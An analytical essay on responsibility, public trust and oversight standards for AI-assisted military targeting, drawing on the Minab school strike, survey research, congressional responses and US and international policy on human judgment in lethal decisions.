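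Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?*, an essay on AI in warfare, claims that people who control their actions but not the reasoning behind them cannot call the decision their own. This is too strict if it means the reasoning must originate with the person who decides. By that standard, hardly any commander would ever have owned the decision to strike, because intelligence staff did most of the work on target lists long before the current software existed. Zeiser accepts that relying on other people's research and testimony is practically unavoidable.

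In a more plausible version, a person can make someone else's reasoning her own by examining it, as a judge does when she adopts a lawyer's argument after testing it against the other side's. A commander might ask how old the depot entry is, study last month's images and conclude that the building still holds weapons. If different evidence would have led her to refuse, the decision to strike is hers, even though the software proposed it and even if she turns out to be wrong.

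The essay is more convincing when it warns that software can steer people by controlling which choices they see, which Talbert calls the triage trap. So a commander who has examined the reasons for a strike may still own the decision only in part. Zeiser suggests that attributability may come in degrees, depending on how well the user understands the tool and how closely the values built into it match her own.

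Members of the public seem to see ownership similarly. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, Liu and Li (2026) had 300 adults each read one of three versions of a fictional case in which a legal decision turned out to be inappropriate. Participants then gave ratings from 1 to 7.

| AI's role | Human reviewer's role | Decision was the reviewer's own | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
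|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched and organised documents | Assessed the evidence and made the recommendation | 5.66 | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Made a recommendation and explained it | Could inspect the evidence and reject the recommendation | 4.70 | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis | Mainly checked for obvious procedural errors, then confirmed | 3.88 | 3.87 | 4.76 |

The versions of the story changed the AI's role, the reviewer's authority and the chances to intervene together, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered. The ownership ratings also partly reflect what participants read in the story. But in the last version, participants held the AI more responsible than the person, although software cannot answer to the people it harms.

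### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone seemingly should answer, although no person meets the conditions for being blamed. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn create such gaps. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument against autonomous weapons. Together, their reasoning runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what happened and knew the relevant facts.
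2. The makers of a learning machine cannot fully predict or control what it does once it has learned from experience.
3. Its operators cannot do so either, since the machine may know more than they do or work too fast for them.
4. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
5. Some harms therefore have nobody who is responsible for them.
6. A just war requires that someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes, so using weapons that typically make this impossible is wrong.

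Matthias stops at the fifth step. He thinks society cannot do without learning machines and must find a new way to deal with the gap. One of his examples is a lift system that learns an office tower's traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might prove that the lifts perform well on average, but it could not have predicted this wait.

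Sparrow defends the fourth step by arguing that responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and punishment requires suffering. He thinks damaging or switching off a robot would not convince a victim's relatives that it had suffered for what it did. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too immature to be responsible themselves. His last step rests on respect for the enemy. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing people, he writes, we treat them "like vermin".

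Other philosophers reject some of these steps. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* disputes the fourth. States in the UN weapons talks took the opposite view, affirming that accountability cannot pass to machines (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a gap, and that a gap is not necessarily a problem. Some accidents are nobody's fault. Sparrow accepts this even in war, and objects only to weapons that make such cases typical.

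The second and third steps also depend on what people need to be able to predict. A commander may know a list's error rate without knowing which entries are wrong. Sparrow considers a similar case, in which an officer orders artillery fire knowing that some shells may land off target, and remains responsible if they do. He grants that this comparison may be close enough for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, but thinks it fails for machines that choose their own targets based on something like beliefs, desires and values. Software that labels buildings is much closer to the artillery, so the argument applies to it less directly.

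### When a person signs

Sparrow accepts that decision support avoids the gap for a while, because a person must approve the attack, but he thinks a version of the gap returns whenever people rely crucially on an AI's judgement. He gives the example of a fighter pilot whose display marks other aircraft with icons as friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, the pilot controls the trigger but does not know what he is shooting at. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* raises the same concern about military decision support.

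Matthias doubts that human checking can help. His example is software that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. He argues that if an expert could check every diagnosis, nobody would need the software. This argument is weaker for targeting, because checking a target can be much easier than finding it. An analyst might need months to find one hidden depot among 10,000 buildings, but only an afternoon to study the building that the software picked out. Matthias's objection does apply when one analyst must review 40 proposals an hour.

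Once someone has signed off on a target, there is a person to blame, and she may deserve the blame if she had a fair chance to check. But the decision may still not express anyone's judgement, which Zeiser calls an attributability gap. This gap can exist even when the software is right and the target is lawful, and punishing the person who signed does not close it.

### Deploying, sharing and accepting responsibility

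Filler replies that any gap results from an institution's choice, because commanders can delegate the execution of a task but not responsibility for it. Under US Navy rules, a captain remains responsible if her ship negligently collides with another while she is asleep. This approach gives the people who deploy a system a strong reason to test it and staff it properly. But a captain who loses her command for training her crew badly is answering for the training, not for steering the ship. Similarly, a general who deploys targeting software can answer for how the force tests and uses it without having judged whether the building was a depot.

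Others reply that responsibility is shared. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, locates it in the military chain of command. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI leaves us with too many responsible people rather than too few. In his view, people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. A careful lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck deserves no blame, but he owes the parents an account of what happened. He would wrong them further if he dismissed the death as nothing to do with him.

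Kiener applies this to a self-driving car whose software misclassifies a brief gap in fog as a clear road and speeds the car up. The owner has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet, and the car crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, so both the engineer and the owner must answer for it. Adding more people does not release anyone, because they do not divide the responsibility between them. People who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer, and it may make sense to ask them first.

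On this view, many people would owe the carpenter's family an answer. But Kiener accepts that a short answer can be enough, such as that one did one's best and failed for reasons beyond one's control. The family could hear this from eight people and still not learn who judged the building to be a depot. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026), a polemical paper, argues that when designers, data engineers, military controllers and political leaders share responsibility, none of them may fully "own" the action, and sharing responsibility becomes a way to evade it. On Kiener's account, they at least cannot excuse themselves by saying that others were involved too.

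Zeiser mentions a proposal called "blank check responsibility", under which someone agrees in advance to answer for whatever the machine does. This is fairer than choosing someone after the event, and it lets the victim's family know who is responsible. But it provides responsibility without attributability, because promising to take the blame for a judgement does not make it one's own. The promise also needs to be voluntary. A general can refuse to deploy a system she does not trust, but a lieutenant whose job includes accepting responsibility for the software's mistakes has little choice.

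### The moral crumple zone

A responsibility gap leaves nobody to blame, but an institution can also blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame a human operator for an accident when the operator had limited control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

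One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early news reports mainly blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble from a clogged pipe, and designers had built a control room that misled the operators.

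The analyst with 90 seconds per building is in a similar position. A log would show that she approved the workshop as a target, but might not show that last month's images were several menus away. Simpson points out that a military could find it useful to put someone in this position, because it could then hold that person liable and avoid responsibility as an institution. He calls this exploitative. Filler describes a "moral car wash", in which senior leaders claim they lacked knowledge or control, leaving the people below them accountable.

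A responsibility gap can create a moral crumple zone. When a strike kills civilians and nobody clearly deserves the blame, people feel pressure to blame someone, and the person who clicked "approve" is the easiest to find. An inquiry can avoid this by asking what each person could see and could have stopped. The same questions prevent people from using the crumple zone as a general excuse. For example, the system's design does not excuse an analyst who had an afternoon to review the images but never opened them.

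### Advice that nobody would have thought of

Better explanations and more time would not help with every recommendation. Simpson argues that much of AI's military advantage will come from "unpredictable brilliance", meaning plans that work because no human commander would have chosen them. Suppose a system recommends sending a tank into a town. The plan looks wrong because tanks are vulnerable in towns, and commanders would normally send soldiers on foot. The system may have calculated that there are almost no enemy infantry nearby and that the tank can reach a crucial bridge before the enemy finishes its defences, but the commander may be unable to see these calculations.

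She can then rely only on the system's general record. Exercises can provide some of that record, but a real enemy adapts, and nobody finds out how the rejected plan would have turned out. If she follows the advice and soldiers die, Simpson would not blame her, provided she used the system as instructed, and would hold those who authorised and regulate it mainly responsible. She would not deserve praise for a victory either. Simpson extends this to unsurprising recommendations, and expects a "post-heroic era" in which senior commanders no longer earn glory through their judgement.

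This conclusion is plausible for plans like the one with the tank. The commander can own the decision to rely on the system, because she can judge its record and the conditions in which it works, but she can't own the reasoning behind the plan. The advice is most valuable, and she is least able to answer for it, when it differs most from what she would have thought of.

Proposed targets are often easier to check. Software might find a hidden depot through a pattern in thousands of phone records that no analyst could follow. A drone can then film the building, and an analyst can see whether people are unloading rockets. The commander would own a decision based on the film, although she could not have found the building herself. Checking is harder when the claim is about what people intend, as with the men in the vehicle at Barisha. If a pattern in someone's calls is the only evidence that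 he is planning an attack, nobody can check the claim independently, and Simpson's problem applies again.

### Along the chain

Many people shape a proposed target before it reaches a commander, and each can own only the choices they were able to judge.

| Who | What they choose | What they often cannot see | What they can own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data labellers | Whether a training image shows a depot | The buildings that the software will later assess | The care they took over the labels |
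| Developers | Training data, tests and how the software expresses doubt | How a force will use the software in a particular war | The design and honest reporting of its limits |
| Integrators | Which databases to connect and what users see | Individual targets | Whether users can find and question the reasons |
| Officers who set thresholds | How many wrong entries to accept in return for more right ones | Which entries are wrong | The trade-off |
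| Analysts | Whether the evidence supports the label | Evidence that the software left out | The identification, if they had time to make it |
| Lawyers | Whether to advise that the attack is lawful | Errors in the facts they receive | The legal advice |
| Commanders | Whether to attack | Much of the work behind the file | The decision to attack, if they judged the reasons |
| Political leaders | The aims and pace of the war, and how much civilian harm to risk | Individual strikes | The policy, including the time it leaves for review |

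In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026) answer developers who say that they only build the tool. They use a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. They argue that if you design a model that chooses the track, you bear moral responsibility for what it does, even though you never pull a lever.

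Integrators, who fit software into an existing organisation, get less attention than developers and users. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) argues that they should tell developers how people will use a system and teach users to interpret and question its output. When something goes wrong, people usually blame "design faults" or "user error" and overlook the integrators, whose job was to connect developers and users. The paper gives an example from 1942, when the Japanese navy kept using the same codeword for Midway Island and so helped American codebreakers discover its plan to attack. Better training for the people who used the codes could have prevented this. The paper concerns decisions to go to war, but targeting depends on the same work. At Minab, an analyst's warning reportedly never reached the target database because nobody had connected the two systems.

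Everyone in the chain can do their part carefully and still leave nobody responsible for the most important claim. For example, the labellers may label their images correctly, the integrator may connect the databases, and the lawyer may give sound advice about attacking a depot, but nobody may check whether the building is still a depot. A force can prevent this only by assigning a particular person to answer that question and giving them the time and evidence to do it.

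### Two commanders

The Iran campaign averaged roughly 340 strikes a day. One commander approving all of them in a 12-hour day would have had about two minutes per strike, while ten commanders sharing the work would have had about 21 minutes per strike.

Suppose one commander has two minutes to review the supposed depot. She looks at the picture and the label and signs. A second commander asks how old the database entry is, learns that it is four years old and requests last month's images. In many cases she would discover the mistake and refuse. But suppose she and her analyst mistake the stacked timber for weapons crates and she signs too, so the strike kills the carpenter in both cases.

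| Condition | Commander who signs after a brief look | Commander who investigates first |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the reasons | No, since she would have approved almost any building with that label | Yes, although she misread the evidence |
| Had the power to refuse | Formally, but she knew of nothing that would justify refusing | Yes, and she knew what would have justified it |
| Can answer for the decision | She can say that she followed the procedure and trusted the system | She can say what she believed about the building and why |

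The second commander owns a mistaken decision to attack. If the first commander could have looked for longer, she owns the choice to sign without investigating, which may be the more serious fault. If her superiors allowed her only two minutes, they own much of that choice. On Kiener's view, she would still owe the carpenter's family an answer, but she could tell them only about her workload and the software's record. The second commander could tell them that she mistook timber for weapons crates, and they could ask her why she did not keep watching until she was sure.

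## Public trust and political risk

Political risk depends on what people find out about a strike and how they judge it, so it can differ sharply from legal and ethical risk. A government can lose public support over a lawful attack on a missile launcher if a video shows that it killed four people who lived nearby. A force that unlawfully bombs a carpenter's workshop may face no political consequences if there are no reporters in the district and it records the strike as "depot destroyed".

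Unlawful or careless strikes can stay hidden for years. American officials long described their air wars in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan as the most precise in history. In 2021, New York Times reporters examined more than 1,300 Pentagon documents and visited dozens of strike sites. They found that the military routinely failed to tell civilians from combatants and rarely faced consequences, according to Inkstick's *Do Civilian Deaths Reduce Support for the Pentagon?* The Pentagon ordered reforms the following year, long after many of the strikes.

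### How people judge civilian deaths

People judge strikes by more than their results. Lushenko (2022) asks why the public seems to consider French drone strikes in Africa more legitimate than American ones when the threat, the type of drone and the civilian casualties are the same. He treats legitimacy as a measurable belief, separate from whether a strike was legal.

Public support for using force depends heavily on whether civilian deaths appear intentional. In a Cornell dissertation that Inkstick summarises, Stephen Roblin ran six survey experiments, two of them with nationally representative American samples. Support fell when he described civilian deaths as foreseeable rather than accidental, and fell further when he described them as intentional. Roblin concludes that people rely on moral intuition and not on legal rules, but the two are hard to separate because both condemn killing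 civilians on purpose. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) cites other research in which public preferences often matched principles of international law even when nobody mentioned the law.

If Roblin is right, an armed force that relies on target lists could lose public trust when people learn how often the lists are wrong. A commander who knows a list's error rate can foresee roughly how many strikes will go wrong, and once the public knows the rate too, those strikes no longer look like accidents. In the Minab case, the report that commanders went ahead despite warnings about old intelligence may have done similar damage by making the deaths look foreseeable.

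The method of attack also affects opinion. Allison and colleagues showed 1,046 American adults hypothetical strikes that varied in expected civilian deaths, effectiveness and type of weapon. Expected deaths had the largest effect, but people often preferred the more lethal of two strikes when it used a more accepted weapon. The experiment did not include AI, but its results make it plausible that people would judge the same deaths differently if software had chosen the target.

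### Blaming the person or the machine

*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) describes three survey experiments, with a representative sample of the US public, on a situation similar to the one this report covers. The experiments varied how much of the work a human or a machine did, and measured how much people blamed the drone operator when a mistake killed civilians. People blamed the operator less when the machine was more autonomous. Their trust in the system's reliability barely changed, but a more personal kind of trust declined.

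Two sets of experiments outside the military seem at first to contradict this. Avery (2022) asked people about a crash involving a semi-autonomous car and a racially biased bail decision made with an algorithm's help. In both cases, participants assigned most of the fault to the person who took over from the machine, even when that person was badly placed to prevent the harm. Avery calls this "fumble bias", and it supports Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone.

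The results are compatible, because an operator can be blamed less than for a fully manual strike but still more than anyone else. How much blame the person receives may depend on how active they appear. Avery's operators had taken over from the machine, whereas participants in Liu and Li's experiment held the AI more responsible than a reviewer who mainly confirmed its work. An analyst who clicks "approve" after 90 seconds falls somewhere between these cases, so it is hard to predict whether the public would blame her or the software.

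Zwald and colleagues measured how much people blamed operators, but their result doesn't show whether the blame that operators escape goes to commanders, political leaders or nobody.

### Support before anything goes wrong

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany, conducted in January 2026, shortly before the Iran war. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Identifying potential targets for air strikes scored above the midpoint of 4 in every country. A defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention scored lowest in every country, but it fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom, where it averaged 3.89.

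General views about AI predicted support far better than moral opposition to autonomous killing did. The standardised association with support across all six uses was 0.63 for believing that AI benefits society and −0.02 for moral opposition. Moral opposition was more clearly associated with lower support for the fully autonomous system alone, at −0.17. Jungherr and colleagues conclude that public resistance is likely to be selective and strongest against lethal force without human oversight.

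American polls also show strong support for human involvement in lethal decisions. In Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), 79 percent said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, with no difference between Democrats and Republicans. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which surveyed 2,200 adults a week after the Minab strike, 75 percent agreed that lethal decisions should involve meaningful human judgement and "not be left entirely" to AI.

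A force can nominally satisfy most of these respondents with very little review. An analyst who has 90 seconds to review a target still makes the final decision, so the decision is not left entirely to AI.

Opinion also depends on how the question is put. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons* (2025) reports a Gallup survey of 3,128 Americans in which 48 percent opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 percent supported it. Support rose to 53 percent if another country was developing them. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults in March and April. Many were sceptical about AI in war, but a plurality supported the military's use of it to identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran. The interviewers had said that this speed was impossible without AI and had not mentioned mistakes, though some respondents brought up the school themselves.

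These surveys suggest that a force could shorten its reviews for years without losing much public support, since most people hear only that a human approves each strike. The political damage would come later, when a mistake revealed how little review each approval involved.

### Washington after Minab

President Trump blamed Iran for the school strike on 7 March. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, did not repeat the claim, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. He said that the strike was under investigation and that the United States does not target civilians.

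On 12 March, Jacobs, Ansari and Crow (2026) led a letter to Hegseth that 120 House Democrats signed, according to The National's *US Democrats demand answers to Iran primary school bombing* (2026). They asked whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified the target's accuracy. That month 46 senators sent similar questions, which the Office of Senator Patty Murray published, and requested a copy of the procedures that service members use to verify AI-generated targets. A letter from the Office of Senator Warnock (2026) asked the Senate Armed Services Committee to find out who had approved the targets and what role AI had played.

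Iran International noted that every member of the Senate's Democratic caucus except John Fetterman had signed the senators' letter. No Republican signed it, so it is weak evidence that the strike reduced Republican support for the government. The lack of Republican signatures also limited what the letters could achieve, because Democrats were in the minority in both houses and could not force the Pentagon to answer.

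More than four months after the strike, 25 senators wrote again. They saw "no justification for withholding an unclassified accounting" of what happened, according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, and asked for a plan to prevent a similar strike.

On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan group of House members, held a hearing on military AI. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, a university and two policy institutes, none of whom spoke for the Pentagon. According to Oliverio, witnesses told the commission that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

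Jason Crow wrote to Hegseth again on 13 October, asking for the inquiry's status and a publication date. Two days later, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) quotes a policy analyst who said sardonically that the administration did not want to remind voters of the dead schoolchildren. The Pentagon had not announced a publication date by 23 October, according to EconoTimes. On 2 November, the day before the elections, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, were still proposing questions for lawmakers to ask defence officials about AI targeting and civilian protection.

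### "A human approved it" and "the AI did it"

There is little sign that human approval reassured the critics. The House members wanted to know whether anyone had verified the target, which approval alone does not establish, and the senators wanted to see the procedure. But these critics were mostly opponents of the war or campaigners for civilian protection, and might have distrusted any answer. The polls described above show that many Americans consider human approval necessary, but not whether they consider it sufficient. None asked whether, after Minab, it reassured people that a person had made the final decision.

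Officials at first pointed to human error for Minab, and they did not try to blame the software. Public attention still turned quickly to AI, as CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* describes. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that this debate was too narrow because people asked whether an AI system had mistaken a school for a military target and paid less attention to the larger targeting organisation the system belonged to.

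In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) links Minab to earlier strikes. After a 2015 strike killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan, the United States called it a "tragic incident". After another strike in Afghanistan killed ten civilians in 2021, seven of them children, it called that strike a "tragic mistake". The philosophers Matthew Talbert and Jessica Wolfendale, in *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*, argue that such language wrongly excuses the people involved.

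Blaming the AI could therefore become a new version of an old excuse. Zwald and colleagues' results suggest that it might help an operator. It would probably help a government less, because the government chose to use the AI and told the public that people remained in control. Blaming human error may help a government more, as long as it never has to name the person or explain the conditions they worked under.

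### Google, Anthropic and the right to refuse

An armed force also needs the trust of its suppliers and their staff. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the company's work on Project Maven. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," they wrote. Google replied that its technology only flagged images for human review and was for non-offensive uses. Employees kept protesting despite this assurance, and in June the company said it would not renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

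Maven continued after Google withdrew, and Google later took on more military work. It removed its pledge on weapons in February 2025, and that July it was one of four companies to receive Pentagon contracts for AI, according to Axios.

Anthropic was another of the four. In late February 2026, Hegseth gave the company a deadline to allow the military broader use of Claude or lose a $200 million contract, according to Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026). Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons and that such surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, said it had no wish to do either of the things Anthropic feared, but that a supplier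 should not dictate military decisions.

In early March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before given an American company. That month Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had sued and that the military was still using Claude while phasing it out over six months. The Pentagon also signed an agreement with OpenAI.

The Pentagon has a good argument about accountability. Voters can remove a government but not a company's directors, and a military cannot easily plan operations around each supplier's ethical objections. But voters can only judge uses of AI that they know about. When a use is secret, a supplier may be one of the few parties outside the government able to object. Both disputes drew wide attention to military work that few people had been following.

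Nearly half of the 1,541 registered voters in Change Research's March survey sided with Anthropic over Hegseth. In ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 53 percent of respondents said companies should have the right to keep their AI out of applications such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Neither of Anthropic's conditions covered a list of proposed targets that a person then approves, so supporting Anthropic does not imply opposing machine-assisted targeting.

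### Secrecy and accountability

Armed forces have sound reasons to keep some information secret. An enemy who knows which signs the software looks for can hide or fake them, and a published image may reveal what a satellite can see. But people outside the military cannot judge a decision if they know only that someone approved it, and much of the information they need would give an enemy little help.

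| What the public needs to know | What a force could publish | What it could reasonably withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The level of command that approved the strike | Names of serving officers |
| What the reviewer knew | The age of the record, the time spent on it and any warnings shown | The images and intercepted messages |
| How reliable the list was | The overall error rate in a past campaign | The signs that the software looks for |
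| What has changed since | A summary of the failures and remedies | Weaknesses that the force has not yet fixed |

Members of Congress with the right clearance could examine much of the last column in private. That would help voters only if they trusted those members to report serious failures.

Some defence organisations already publish more than assurances. *Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022), an Australian government report, examines a planned system for controlling uncrewed vehicles. It describes a display, based on the laws of war, that takes an operator through nine required steps before releasing a weapon. It also warns that gaps in policy, including on who is accountable for decisions made by and with AI, expose the defence department to "significant reputational and operational damage". It is easier to be this open about a research system than about a strike that has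 killed children.

The reported plan to hold the Minab findings until after the midterms is hard to defend on security grounds, because if publishing them would help Iran, it would still do so after the election. An unfinished investigation would be a better reason for delay, and the Pentagon said in March that it could not comment while one was under way. But the senators were asking for an unclassified account of a report that had reportedly reached senior officials in April.

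Disclosure also depends on what a force records. Declassifying the file on the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi would not have shown whether software helped choose the target, because Central Command could not tell.

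## How much oversight a machine-first decision needs

None of the main official standards on military AI specifies how long a person must spend reviewing a target that software has proposed, or what evidence the person must see. Several apply only to weapons, so they do not cover a list of proposed targets.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The best-known American standard is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the Pentagon last revised it in 2023. Under the directive, a weapon's design must let the people who command and operate it apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The phrase has lacked a clear definition (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Some vagueness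 is useful, since the amount of judgment that suits intercepting a rocket would be far too little for striking a family home. But a force could also call 90 seconds of review per building appropriate, and the wording would give critics little basis to object.

The directive also requires testing, and people must be able to intervene if a weapon starts behaving in unintended ways, according to the summary in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. It bans no type of weapon, though people commonly believe it does. Lawfare explains that it only determines when a highly autonomous system needs an extra formal review before development. Outsiders cannot easily tell how strict these reviews are because the Pentagon has disclosed little about them, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

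Whether a weapon needs the extra review depends largely on who selects its targets. Gubrud (2015) criticised the original version for exempting "semi-autonomous" weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. The exemption applies however the person makes the selection, so a weapon qualifies whether an analyst accepts 40 proposals an hour or spends an afternoon on each file.

Software like Maven, which the Pentagon does not consider a weapon, mostly falls outside the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would change this by treating the software that links detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan 2026) prefers updating the existing definitions. Either approach faces the problem that one system can fit several categories. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous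 Weapons Will Remain Elusive* gives the example of a gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. The gun's category depends on the mode its crew has chosen.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December. Some of the new guidance may stay secret, since the memorandum also called for a classified annex.

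The memorandum orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to adopt only AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This definition is a weak safeguard for a target list, because correcting the database after a mistaken strike would arguably satisfy it. The passage on accountability covers censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, but not wrongly chosen targets.

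Horowitz, who helped write the earlier policies, told Breaking Defense that he saw "a lot more continuity here than change". He may be right about the memorandum, but its practical effect depends on the missing directive. A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and former Marine, asked the Pentagon how the update would prevent friendly fire caused by weapons or by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". He also asked which staff were responsible for reducing the risk to civilians from the weapons and the recommendations.

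The old directive never mentions a human in the loop, as Horowitz has pointed out, but officials have described it as if it did. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a statement that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop".

Congress has considered rules of its own. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, finished on 10 June, repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop a system, and that the military keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon, according to Liang. Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that because the military had used so much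 decision support to plan strikes on Iran, lawmakers now wanted "some kind of governance around those too". On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to put robust rules in the bill.

### Meaningful human control and the UN talks

Other governments and organisations use different words. The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional education, compares several of them.

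| Standard | Key words | Does it reach decision support? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Only as part of a weapon |
| Senate committee's draft bill | The same words, plus "ultimate human responsibility" | Probably, since it covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons |
| NATO's principles on AI | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Yes |
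| British defence policy | "appropriate human oversight" | Yes |
| Statement by 42 states, September 2025 | "meaningful human control" | No, it concerns autonomous weapons |
| ICRC | Tools should support human decisions and not replace them | Yes |

Meaningful human control is a contested standard that requires a person to have enough understanding, time and authority to direct the use of force and answer for it. Its supporters developed it for autonomous weapons, but its conditions also apply to a target proposed by data analysis. It is stricter than "appropriate" judgement because a person who understands nothing about a target cannot meet it by signing an approval. However, there is no agreement on how much understanding or time makes control meaningful. The two standards can lead to different conclusions, as in Horowitz's example of a missile that searches for its own target after launch.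 The commander has exercised judgement in firing the missile, but whether she controls it depends on whether limits set before launch count as control.

The ICRC's position applies most directly to software such as Maven, but it is hard to tell whether the software supports or replaces a decision when an analyst reads its proposal first. One test is to hide the recommendation and ask the officer to defend the attack from the rest of the file. If she can't, the software has replaced at least part of her decision.

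International negotiations have focused on weapons. According to The Science Diplomat, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed in November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write a text, and the governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Unless the negotiators define autonomy very broadly, the text will not cover a machine-generated list of targets that a person approves.

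### Three answers to how much is enough

The most demanding view is that a person must judge each attack afresh, from the evidence, shortly before it happens. Facts change after a commander writes a rule or an analyst fills in a record, as they did when the carpenter moved into the former depot. Legal duties also apply to each attack separately. Someone who has studied the building can later explain the attack by citing what she saw. Finding enough people to make these judgements is less of an obstacle than it seems, at least in a planned campaign. But a new judgement based on an outdated file would not have saved the school in Minab.

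Others hold that limits set in advance can suffice. A commander decides before the fighting which kinds of target the force may attack, where, for how long and at what risk to civilians. She has more time and better advice than an officer at three in the morning with 40 proposals waiting, and her rule applies equally strictly to every proposal. Wood makes the same point about control by comparison with a thermostat. A limit can even catch errors that reviewers miss. If the force had barred attacks on any building whose identification was more than a year old, the school would probably have come off the strike plan without anyone having to recognise it as a school. But limits work badly when they depend on the label that is wrong, so a rule to attack only depots would not protect the carpenter.

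A third group wants people to exercise control during design, testing and use. By the time an officer sees a proposal, many other people have shaped it. If they chose badly, she has 90 seconds to correct choices made over years. The poorly trained Patriot crews were in a similar position. This group thinks a force should test software where it will be used, train reviewers on its typical mistakes, and withdraw it when conditions change. All of this costs money. The Senate bill would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that systems work against adaptive enemies, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, as Liang reports.

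People who favour one of these answers can accept much of the others. Those who rely on advance limits also want the software tested, and limits are acceptable to those who want a fresh judgement. They disagree mainly about whether a force may attack something that no person has considered individually.

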